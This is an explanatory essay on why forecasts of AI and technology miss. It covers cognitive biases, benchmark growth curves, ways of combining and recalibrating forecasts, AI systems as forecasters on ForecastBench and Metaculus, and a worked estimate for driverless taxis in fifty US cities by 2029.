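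The number of radiologists is one of the better subjects for a 2029 forecast because the result can be checked against Medicare's enrolment records. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* (2025) reports a projection that the number will rise from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055, even if the number of training places stops growing. Linear interpolation gives about 39,300 in 2029. Most of the radiologists who will qualify by then are already in training, so the main way AI could reduce the 2029 total is by causing more existing radiologists to leave. According to the American College of Radiology, 2.5% of radiologists left the workforce in 2022, up from 1.1% in 2014.

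## Why forecasts miss: the known biases

Forecasters' errors over the past decade have been more lopsided than random errors, which would make events come earlier than forecast about as often as later. Psychologists have measured several habits of thought that distort forecasts, and other distortions come from who makes the forecasts, what they gain from them and which ones people remember.

### Confusing a demonstration with a product

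Brooks thinks people go wrong by confusing four processes that move at different speeds. A research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take much longer. Researchers published the first mathematical models of neurons in 1943 and settled on today's basic type in 1960, but networks of these models didn't beat rival methods of labelling images until 2012. Publicity moves far faster. Brooks says that in mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advert for AI agents, and a year later it was hard to find one with AI adverts for anything else. Deployment at scale takes decades, and reshaping an economy takes more than 50 years of deployment.

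Once an idea works in the laboratory, improvements arrive every six months or so, and observers assume that products will follow at the same pace. In the Econlib interview *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks recalled a story announcing that driverless cars had arrived in Tokyo, although the service was one taxi that made four round trips a day on a fixed route with a person in the driver's seat.

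Even people who use a tool can overrate it. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since, but the trial is a reason not to assume that a capable tool is a useful one.

A reader objected to Brooks that these cycles are getting shorter. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months. Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different, which doesn't answer whether the cycles have shortened. His own scorecard for 2026 includes a very fast hardware deployment, the V-2 rocket, which Germany first used in combat in September 1944 and launched more than 3,000 times in the next eight months. The speed of deployment therefore depends partly on how badly someone wants the product and what they will pay. Brooks's argument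 is stronger for the economy, since electricity took decades to measurably raise productivity.

This confusion makes forecasts of products too early. It can also make forecasts of capability too late, if someone sees little change in shops and offices and concludes that the technology has stalled.

### Planning from inside the project

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. People can fall into it even when they know that most similar projects ran late. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) gives Kahneman's explanation that people take an "inside view", thinking through the steps of their own project, when they should also take an "outside view" and ask how long similar projects took.

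Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. On average, the students predicted 34 days but took 56. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, they predicted an average of 49 days, and fewer than half met even that prediction. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

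In another experiment, students thought aloud while making their predictions. They mostly described how the work would go and said little about earlier projects. When the researchers asked about past delays, the students tended to blame one-off events outside their control, which gave them no reason to expect another delay. The bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the new prediction.

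The students who predicted a later finish still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A company's schedule could likewise be far too early and still show which of its projects will finish first.

Large projects also tend to go over budget. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), planners would have to add 40% to a typical railway cost forecast to have an even chance of staying within budget, and about 68% to have a 90% chance. The missed dates for Moon landings and robotaxis fit this pattern of optimistic forecasts.

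However, a Moon lander that refuels in orbit has no predecessors to compare it with, unlike a railway. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) favours the outside view for most projects but concedes that comparable ones are harder to find when the technology is new, and that the method can miss outcomes with no precedent. The outside view corrects the optimism of people running a project, but it can mislead forecasters when a field has just changed. A forecaster who relied on past AI progress in 2022 would have expected slower progress than actually occurred.

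### Drawing straight lines through curved growth

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 Swiss university students to estimate, without a calculator, how many cases of an imaginary disease a country would have in 30 days if it started with 974 and the number grew by 26% a day. The answer is about a million, but the median student said 15,000. Adding 26% of the original 974 every day gives about 8,600, so the median answer was much closer to the result of linear growth than to the correct answer.

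Other students heard that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. Their median answer was 256,000, roughly the result of eight doublings instead of ten. More than 80% of the students in each group thought most of the others had guessed too low, but knowing about the bias didn't protect them. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics make this mistake.

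Straight-line thinking can make estimates too high as well as too low. In the first study of *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

Benchmark scores can't grow exponentially for ever, because they stop at 100%. They often follow an S-shaped curve instead. At first a system can solve only the few easiest problems, then it quickly gets through the large middle group, and finally only a few very hard ones remain. A common way to measure progress along such a curve is by the odds of solving a problem:

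> odds = share solved ÷ share not solved

A score of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204. A score of 4% means odds of 4 to 96, or 0.0417, which is slightly more than double. Multiplying the odds by the same factor raises a score from 10% to 18.5%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. Todd's comparison with a rise from 10% to 20% was close, but doubling the score is a good approximation only for low scores, and it is impossible for a score of 60%, which would exceed 100%.

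Suppose a score starts at 2% and its odds double every three months. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first two results soon falls far behind:

| Months | Score if the odds keep doubling | Straight line through the first two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% |
| 6 | 8% | 6% |
| 12 | 25% | 10% |
| 18 | 57% | 14% |
| 24 | 84% | 17% |
| 30 | 95% | 21% |

When scores are near a benchmark's maximum, the error reverses and forecasts tend to be too high. A straight line through the scores at 18 and 24 months would predict 111% six months later, which is above the maximum possible score. In the survey of forecasts for 2025, forecasters overestimated progress on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where AI already scored 55% at the start. That fits the pattern, though it is a single case.

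Forecasters who think in odds can still be badly wrong, because the odds don't always grow steadily. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), the best scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and then OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% that December. The odds of a correct answer had doubled seven times within a year.

Exponential growth can also be too slow to matter. Breaking a common form of encryption requires finding the prime factors of a number at least 1,024 bits long. In 2001 a quantum computer factored 15, a four-bit number, and by late 2024 the record was 35 bits. The largest number factored had doubled 31 times in 23 years, but Brooks estimates that reaching 1,024 bits at the same exponential rate could take another 500 years.

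### Expecting a faster pace to fade

When progress suddenly speeds up, part of the speedup is often luck, so a sensible forecaster expects some of it to disappear. Todd used this reasoning in early 2025 to choose a compromise between AI's old and new trends.

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. Over two years, it will grow 11-fold at the old pace and 64-fold at the new one. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of five and a half months predicts 21-fold growth. Her forecast will be about a third of the true figure if the faster pace lasts and almost twice the true figure if the old one returns. Assuming a pace in between limits her worst error but makes her wrong in either case. If she thinks the pace will follow one trend or the other, she should assign a probability to each and little to the paces in between.

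The faster pace lasted, so the compromise made forecasts too slow. Todd adds that he gave too little weight to a further acceleration. The evidence for this bias is thin because it comes mainly from one forecaster explaining his own mistakes in hindsight. There is some indirect support from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where individual participants failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But the formula did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly, so its success is weak evidence about how to treat a sudden acceleration.

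### Ranges that are too narrow

Overconfident forecasters assign too little probability to outcomes they haven't imagined. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who works on machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted how AI would score on tests in June 2022. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, they predicted 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Grey and Segerie report that the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the forecasters predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

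The central forecast was too low, and the range around it was too narrow. A forecaster who also predicted 12.7% but gave a 10% chance to scores above 50% would have been just as wrong about the most likely result, but would have warned readers that a large jump was possible.

The thesis students made the same mistake about their own work. Only about 38% of them finished between their best-case and worst-case dates, and about half finished after the worst case, based on figures from Buehler and colleagues. Their worst-case dates were no more accurate than their ordinary predictions, with an average error of 23.2 days compared with 22.6. The worst-case dates were less biased, but too late for some students and still too early for others.

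Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 show that a forecaster can do better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well inside his range. Grey and Segerie say that forecasters in general underestimated the 2023 results too, but Steinhardt expected slightly more progress on MATH than AI made.

Overconfidence makes errors from other causes more harmful, because people who rely on the forecast don't prepare for outcomes outside its range. It doesn't by itself push forecasts in either direction.

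### What forecasters gain from a date

Like companies, advocates and commentators can gain from forecasting a particular date. People who want AI regulation quickly may benefit from an early date, while opponents of regulation may prefer a distant one. Commentators can attract attention with either.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* offers two explanations for overly optimistic forecasts. Planners may fool themselves, or they may mislead others to get a project approved. Both lead to dates that are too early, so we can't tell from a missed date which one happened. The thesis students had no investors to please and still finished three weeks late on average, so a late product is weak evidence that a company lied.

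Company leaders do seem to err in a different direction from outsiders. In Todd's comparison, outsiders expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, while leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Buehler and colleagues had found the same contrast with no money at stake. People who predicted how long someone else would take over a task gave estimates that were too long. Observers know less about the plan and pay more attention to the other person's past delays.

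The size of leaders' errors depends heavily on the subject. Todd estimates that their AI forecasts have been off by a year or less, while Musk's forecasts for self-driving cars have been off by five years or more. This difference suggests that leaders don't simply exaggerate everything to please investors. Access to unreleased models may make their AI forecasts more accurate, because a forecast for a few months ahead then partly describes what already exists.

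Incentives can affect test scores as well as forecasts. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard, different from the version it released. They also cite research showing that developers often report scores obtained with unusual prompting methods, and that outside testers often get much lower scores. A forecaster who judged the technology correctly could therefore seem to have predicted too little progress when the developer published its score. This can explain some of the higher-than-forecast benchmark scores, but not the mathematical proofs that AI helped to produce in 2026.

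### Who answers, and what people remember

Survey respondents' opinions are not fully independent. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead many of them to make the same mistake. Too many optimists among the respondents would make the median forecast too early, while too few staff from leading companies could make it too late.

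People's memory of forecasts is even more selective. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 29 failed forecasts by 29 people, 12 of them made since 2016. Because the list includes only failures, it can't show how often such forecasts fail. People who remember only successes make the opposite mistake. If 200 commentators each make a bold prediction with a 2% chance of coming true, about four will be right, and people will credit those four with special insight.

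Forecasters also choose which questions to answer. In 2018 Brooks nearly included a forecast that Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200, but he left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. That was wise, and it probably kept a miss off his record. A forecaster who answers only the questions they understand will look more accurate than one who has to answer a fixed list.

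Selection can make schedules too optimistic even when the planners are unbiased. Suppose five companies estimate how long they would need to build a lunar lander, and each would really take six years. Their estimates are honest and right on average, but typically miss by two years in either direction. The shortest of the five will average about 3.7 years, so a customer that always picks the earliest date will get its landers more than two years late on average.

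### The forecaster's own lifetime

The Maes–Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, is the theory that people expect a technology to arrive just before they die. Brooks similarly wrote that people like to think they are "alive at the golden time", but he offered no data.

The theory can be tested by comparing forecasters of different ages. If it is right, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 should forecast an arrival in about 50 years, and a 60-year-old in about 20. If people just tend to say "in about 20 years", age should make no difference. Both explanations predict the same answer at 60, so we can't use examples of ageing enthusiasts to choose between them. Ray Kurzweil, who will be 81 in 2029, seems to fit the theory, but so would anyone of his age who picked a date a few decades ahead.

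Armstrong and Sotala looked in their collection of old predictions for a tendency to date AI's arrival near the end of the forecaster's own expected lifetime, and didn't find one. Newer forecasts are a poor test because their dates, between 2027 and the 2040s, fall within most forecasters' expected lifetimes. If the bias exists, it would make older forecasters' dates too early and could make younger forecasters' dates too late.

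### Forecasts that change what they predict

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chip companies began to plan around this trend, and their trade association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Sarma and colleagues recount that Moore called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up.

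A date can also speed up work by acting as a deadline. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they finished about three-quarters of their projects on the due date. A company leader might announce an unrealistic date to hurry the staff. The product could then be late and still arrive earlier than it would have with a realistic date.

Forecasts can also prevent events. If people believe that dangerous AI is close, companies may pause training or governments may restrict it. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2029 if no company pauses and a 20% chance if companies do, and that the chance of a pause is half the probability a trusted forecaster announces for the milestone. If she announces 60%, the chance of a pause becomes 30%, and the milestone's chance falls to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. If she announces 48% instead, a pause becomes less likely and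 the milestone's chance rises to about 50%. Her forecast matches the resulting chance only if she announces 50%.

Nobody knows how strongly people will react to a warning, so a successful warning can look like a bad forecast. But anyone whose prediction has failed can use this as an excuse. It is believable only if a slowdown visibly happened and lasted long enough to account for the delay, so a pause of a few weeks can't explain a miss of three years.

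### Too slow on tests, too fast on products

Participants in the XPT expected AI test scores to rise more slowly, and green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster, than they did. The same people made both errors, so differences between forecasters can't explain them. Differences in how far ahead they looked can't either, because the AI and climate forecasts both covered no more than about three years. Brooks, in *Robotics*, quotes a saying he credits to Arthur C. Clarke, that people overestimate technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term, but this doesn't explain why errors over the same short period went in opposite directions.

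In the wider record, it does matter who makes the forecast:

| | AI capabilities | Physical products |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | slightly too fast | often years too fast |
| Outside forecasters | too slow | too fast on climate technology, mixed on cars and rockets |

In each column, the leaders' dates lean earlier than the outsiders', as we would expect from the experiments on planners and observers. But both groups also lean earlier for products than for AI capabilities, so the subject of the forecast must matter too.

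One likely cause is that a benchmark record needs only one laboratory to succeed, while a product may need several things to be ready at once. If five laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of reaching a score, the chance that at least one does is 83%. If a product needs a working design, a factory, a permit, trained staff and willing customers, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five are is only 33%. A forecaster who judges each chance correctly but doesn't combine them will predict the record too late and the product too early. Brooks adds that unexpected outside events usually delay deployment, though wars sometimes speed it up.

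The speed of software also affects how forecasts miss. Forecasters underestimated both AI companies' revenue and their models' test scores, so they weren't too optimistic about every kind of product. Physical machines can spread quickly too, and Brooks failed to foresee the growth of Falcon 9 launches and was too pessimistic about Waymo's taxis. But the rocket already worked when he made his forecasts, and the taxis grew out of years of road tests. Whether a technology still has to be made to work, or only has to be expanded, may therefore matter more than whether it is software.

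The choice of questions probably exaggerates the contrast. People who write benchmarks pick problems that current AI fails, so scores start low and have room to rise. People who write questions about products often start from a company's announcement, so their questions include the boldest dates. Forecasters rarely get questions about dull products that companies already make in large numbers.

The XPT evidence is also thinner than it looks, with four closely related results on AI and only two on climate technology. The questions that settle in 2030 will provide a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute will check the forecasts for green hydrogen and carbon capture again, along with those for the share of electricity that comes from solar and wind. Solar panels and wind turbines are also physical products, but factories already make them in huge numbers. If participants were too optimistic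 about all three, the difficulty of building physical things is the better explanation. If they were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture but too cautious about solar and wind, whether the technology was already in large-scale use matters more.

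## How forecasts are corrected and combined

The simplest correction for the known biases is to start from a baseline such as "no change" or "the trend continues", and to depart from it only for a stated reason. Even simple baselines like these can be hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) beat neither one on the 38 settled questions. They still showed skill, outscoring a sample of educated members of the public by 1.82 standard deviations, the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

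### When a simple rule wins

The rules did well partly because many XPT questions were about quantities that change slowly or about unlikely events, which didn't happen. For a rare disaster, "no change" means a forecast of 0%. That scores better than a careful forecaster's 5% as long as the disaster doesn't happen, so the rule looks best in a period without surprises.

A forecast of "no change" fails when a quantity moves quickly. In the survey of AI forecasts for 2025, it would have missed the FrontierMath result by 39 percentage points, while the median forecast missed by less than one. The median was also closer than "no change" on the other four benchmarks.

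Assuming that the trend continues works better when change is fast, but someone has to choose between straight-line growth and steady doubling before the question opens, because the two soon give very different forecasts.

### Why combining forecasts helps

The median of the XPT participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the median was more accurate than about 84% of participants. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat a forecast that the trend would continue.

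Combining works because individual errors partly cancel. For the mean and the Brier score, the gain is exact:

> squared error of the mean = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

If three people give an event probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, their mean forecast is 33%. If the event happens, the three forecasts have an average squared error of 0.487, and the mean forecast has a squared error of 0.444. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.153 and 0.111. Averaging reduces the error by 0.042 in both cases, because the reduction depends only on how much the three forecasts disagree. Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares, which is why a large panel could still be far too low on AI in 2022.

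The mean is only one way to combine the numbers. The median is the middle forecast. The geometric mean of odds takes more work: convert each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the cube root (for three forecasts) and convert back. Here the odds are 0.111, 0.429 and 1.5, their product is 0.0714 and its cube root is 0.415, which is a probability of 29%. The three methods nearly agree in this case, but one extreme answer separates them:

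| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 33% | 30% | 29% |
| 10%, 30%, 99% | 46% | 30% | 63% |
| 0.1%, 30%, 60% | 30% | 30% | 8% |

The median is the safest choice for a large crowd in which some people misread the question or answer carelessly. The geometric mean of odds suits a small group of careful forecasters, where someone who says 0.1% probably has a reason, but it can't be used if anyone says 0% or 100%. The mean is right when the forecasts come from rival models, only one of which can be correct. If a slow-progress model gives 10%, a fast-progress model gives 60%, and each is equally likely to be right, the combined probability is 35%.

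When Metaculus forms teams of forecasters, it combines their forecasts by taking the median on yes-or-no questions and averaging the whole distributions on numerical questions. On multiple-choice questions, it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Any of these averages can be too close to 50%. Suppose an event's probability starts at 50% and three people each find a separate piece of evidence that raises it to 70%. Every average gives 70%, but someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds and reach 93%. If the three had all read the same article, 70% would be right. Forecasters' separate evidence is therefore the reason for "extremising" a combined forecast, which means moving it further from 50%. That reason is weaker for AI, where forecasters tend to read the same reports.

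A group's accuracy also depends on who is in it. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared teams of AI forecasting bots with a team of professional human forecasters. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the humans, where 0 means equal, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because each added bot was weaker than the last. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer tournament, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In spring, Metaculus picked the bots for its team by their results on questions the humans hadn't answered. Picking them by their results on the shared questions would have rewarded luck.

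### Correcting a forecaster's probabilities

Recalibration replaces a stated probability p with a corrected one, p′, using the forecaster's record. A common formula is

> logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

where the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, the correction takes the square root of the odds. A stated 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 3 to 1, which is 75%, and a stated 10% becomes 25%. A value of b below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50% and corrects overconfidence, while a value above 1 extremises them. The other number, a, moves every forecast in the same direction. Setting a to 1.1 triples the odds, so 10% becomes 25% and 50% becomes 75%.

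An analyst estimates a and b by logistic regression, which finds the two values that would have given the forecaster the best average logarithmic score on a set of settled questions. For the overconfident Forecaster C in the scoring examples, the best fit is a = 0 and b = 0.47, which turns C's 95% forecasts into 80% and 5% forecasts into 20%.

C's ten questions are far too few to estimate a and b reliably. If all five events that C put at 95% had happened, instead of four, the best-fitting values of a and b would both be infinite. Analysts therefore need either many questions or a method that keeps a close to 0 and b close to 1 unless there is strong evidence for other values. They should also test the correction on questions they didn't use to fit it, because a formula usually fits the data used to set its parameters better than it fits new data.

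The gains can also depend on the type of question. Metaculus's adjusted forecast, for example, beat the unadjusted crowd forecast on yes-or-no questions about AI but not on numerical ones.

A correction also relies on future errors resembling past ones. Suppose a panel has been underconfident on questions that settle within months, and the best fit is b = 1.5. The correction would lower a 10% forecast for some AI milestone by 2029 to 3.6%. The XPT superforecasters' probabilities for the AI results were already far too low, so lowering them further would have made them worse. Raising all their forecasts by a fixed amount would have improved those on AI but worsened those on green hydrogen and carbon capture, which were already too optimistic.

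Separate corrections for each subject would avoid that problem, and some evidence suggests they are needed. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about a million settled questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts can therefore be well calibrated overall even if they err in opposite directions on two subjects. But separate corrections are hard to estimate for a single subject such as AI, because it has few settled questions and many of their outcomes share the same causes.

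Long-range forecasts are the hardest to correct because almost none have settled. The XPT found almost no link between short-range accuracy and estimates of risks by 2100, so its results don't justify giving more weight to the long-range forecasts of people who are accurate over the short range. When more XPT questions settle in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight.

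### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can now make forecasts too. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI forecasting systems on ForecastBench. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices. The systems can't have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them when the systems respond. The leading entry, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and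 gives the final probability.

In early 2026, superforecasters led ForecastBench with a Brier Index of 70.6%, against 67.9% for the best AI systems, and Kučinskas and colleagues projected that AI would match them in May 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI probably already had. The tests couldn't distinguish the superforecasters from systems by Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, and Cassi's ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions. The institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

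Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from one session in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams and revise often, and research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals. The AI systems have kept improving. They also answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The company is right that the comparison isn't between the best humans and the best machines. The institute says the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

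Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy the market. ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this on more than 400,000 settled forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own basic models had a median index of 51.5% without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1% with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9%.

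These results weaken the case that the AI systems exercise independent judgement. The same doubt applies to the human benchmark, because the superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". The superforecasters' median, with an index score of 75.6%, and Cassi's system, with 76.6%, came closest to beating the market. The human score is based on only 57 settled market questions, so the one-point gap means very little.

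Good Judgment reports another comparison from a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions. The AI system matched the market, partly because it relied on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters held their forecast of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s, and rates were cut. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better by 0.0064, which is too small to show much about skill. Their score would have been much worse than the market's if rates had not been cut.

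Metaculus runs a more direct comparison. It asks ten professional forecasters and the best bots the same questions at the same time, and it hides the professionals' answers from the bots. Wilson gives the bot team's scores:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
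| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The scale is based on the logarithmic score. A score of −20 means the bots gave what happened roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did, and at −0.26 the difference is negligible. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer season, down from nine in spring.

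On 5 September 2026 a bot became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other bots came second and fifth. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, but the result still helped to change some minds. De Neufville had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the answer.

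On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are about as accurate as very good human forecasters, and nobody has shown that they are clearly better. Forecasters had expected this to take longer. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters doubted that beating it would mean much, because so many of its questions reward looking up data.

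### Can they forecast AI?

Nobody has properly tested AI forecasters on questions about AI. Metaculus's spring comparison covered only 99 questions across 17 subjects, one of which was AI. If the questions were split evenly, about six would be on AI, which is far too few to judge any forecaster.

Older evidence suggests that technology is one of the harder subjects for language models to forecast. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* tested twelve models on Metaculus questions from 2024, and all twelve did worse on science and technology than on politics. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.149 on science and technology and 0.120 on politics, where lower is better. Those models are now old, the technology questions may have been harder, and the average question settled after only 38 days.

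According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Some experts see these misses as one large error repeated across related questions, and expect later misses to be smaller. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI. Only the second view gives a good reason to raise today's forecasts, but there are too few independent questions to tell which view is right.

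Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't work, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten, because the system just raises every AI-related number without working out what would follow. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens first. This matters for 2029 because many AI forecasts depend on whether companies slow down. Forecasts that AI systems make several years ahead are untested, because capable AI forecasters haven't existed for that long.

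### A worked example: fifty cities by the end of 2029

Driverless taxis make a good illustration of how to combine a trend, a base rate and judgement. The probabilities below show the method, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. The question is:

> On 31 December 2029, will members of the public be able to hail a driverless taxi in at least 50 of the 100 largest US cities? Nobody may sit in the front seats or follow in a chase car, but remote staff may help. Suburbs served from a larger neighbour do not count separately.

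Waymo served five major cities at the end of 2025. In July 2026 Brooks expected it to reach its target of ten by the end of the year. He describes rival Zoox's service as still not really available to the public in San Francisco, so the starting count leaves Zoox out.

If Waymo's number of cities keeps doubling each year, it will go from 5 in 2025 to 10, 20, 40 and then 80 in 2029. It would pass the target of 50 in about April of that year, leaving eight months for delays. But growth from five cities to ten also fits a steady gain of five a year, which would give only 25 cities in 2029. The year before, the number grew more slowly, from three to five. At that rate, ten cities would become 46 by the end of 2029, just short of the target. To get from ten to 50, the number must grow by 71% a year for three years.

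That is fast for a physical service. Growth of 38% a year, the rate Brooks calls very high for a complex technology, would give 26 cities. Permit problems, cutbacks and accidents have already set back robotaxi companies, and could do so again. But Waymo has met its recent targets for new cities, a company needs only a small fleet to open in one, and other companies' cities would count too.

Since only one of these paths can turn out to be right, the suitable way to combine them is a weighted mean:

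| Path from 2027 to 2029 | Cities in 2029 | Weight | Chance of reaching 50 on this path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | about 80 | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Growth at the 2025 rate | about 46 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Five to ten new cities a year | 25–40 | 45% | 5% | 2% |
| Serious accident or new restrictions | under 25 | 15% | 0% | 0% |

The total is 24%. The first path gets less than 100% because a delay of more than eight months would make it fail. The second gets 40% because Waymo's rivals could add the last four cities. The rough starting estimate for ambitious space projects was 14%, but a higher figure is reasonable here because the taxis already carry paying passengers.

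The answer depends heavily on some of the inputs:

| Change | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Swap the weights on doubling and on five to ten cities a year | 47% |
| Double the weight on a serious setback, and cut the others in proportion | 20% |
| Only 8 cities at the end of 2026 (chances on the first three paths: 65%, 15%, 2%) | 14% |
| 15 cities at the end of 2026 (chances: 95%, 80%, 12%) | 40% |

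The starting count matters as much as most of the argument about growth, so a forecaster should check it first. The forecast also depends on the question's wording. If suburbs counted separately, places such as Chandler, next to Phoenix, would immediately add to the total. If the question ruled out remote help, the probability would fall close to zero.

The number of cities at the end of 2027 won't help much in identifying the growth rate, because it will be about 20 if the number doubles, 17 at the 2025 rate, and 15 to 20 if companies add five to ten cities a year. The difference will be clearer at the end of 2028, with about 40 cities if doubling continues and no more than 30 at the slower rates. Companies' published plans could make the outcome clear sooner. If they haven't named close to 50 cities by the end of 2028, the forecast probability should drop to a few per cent.
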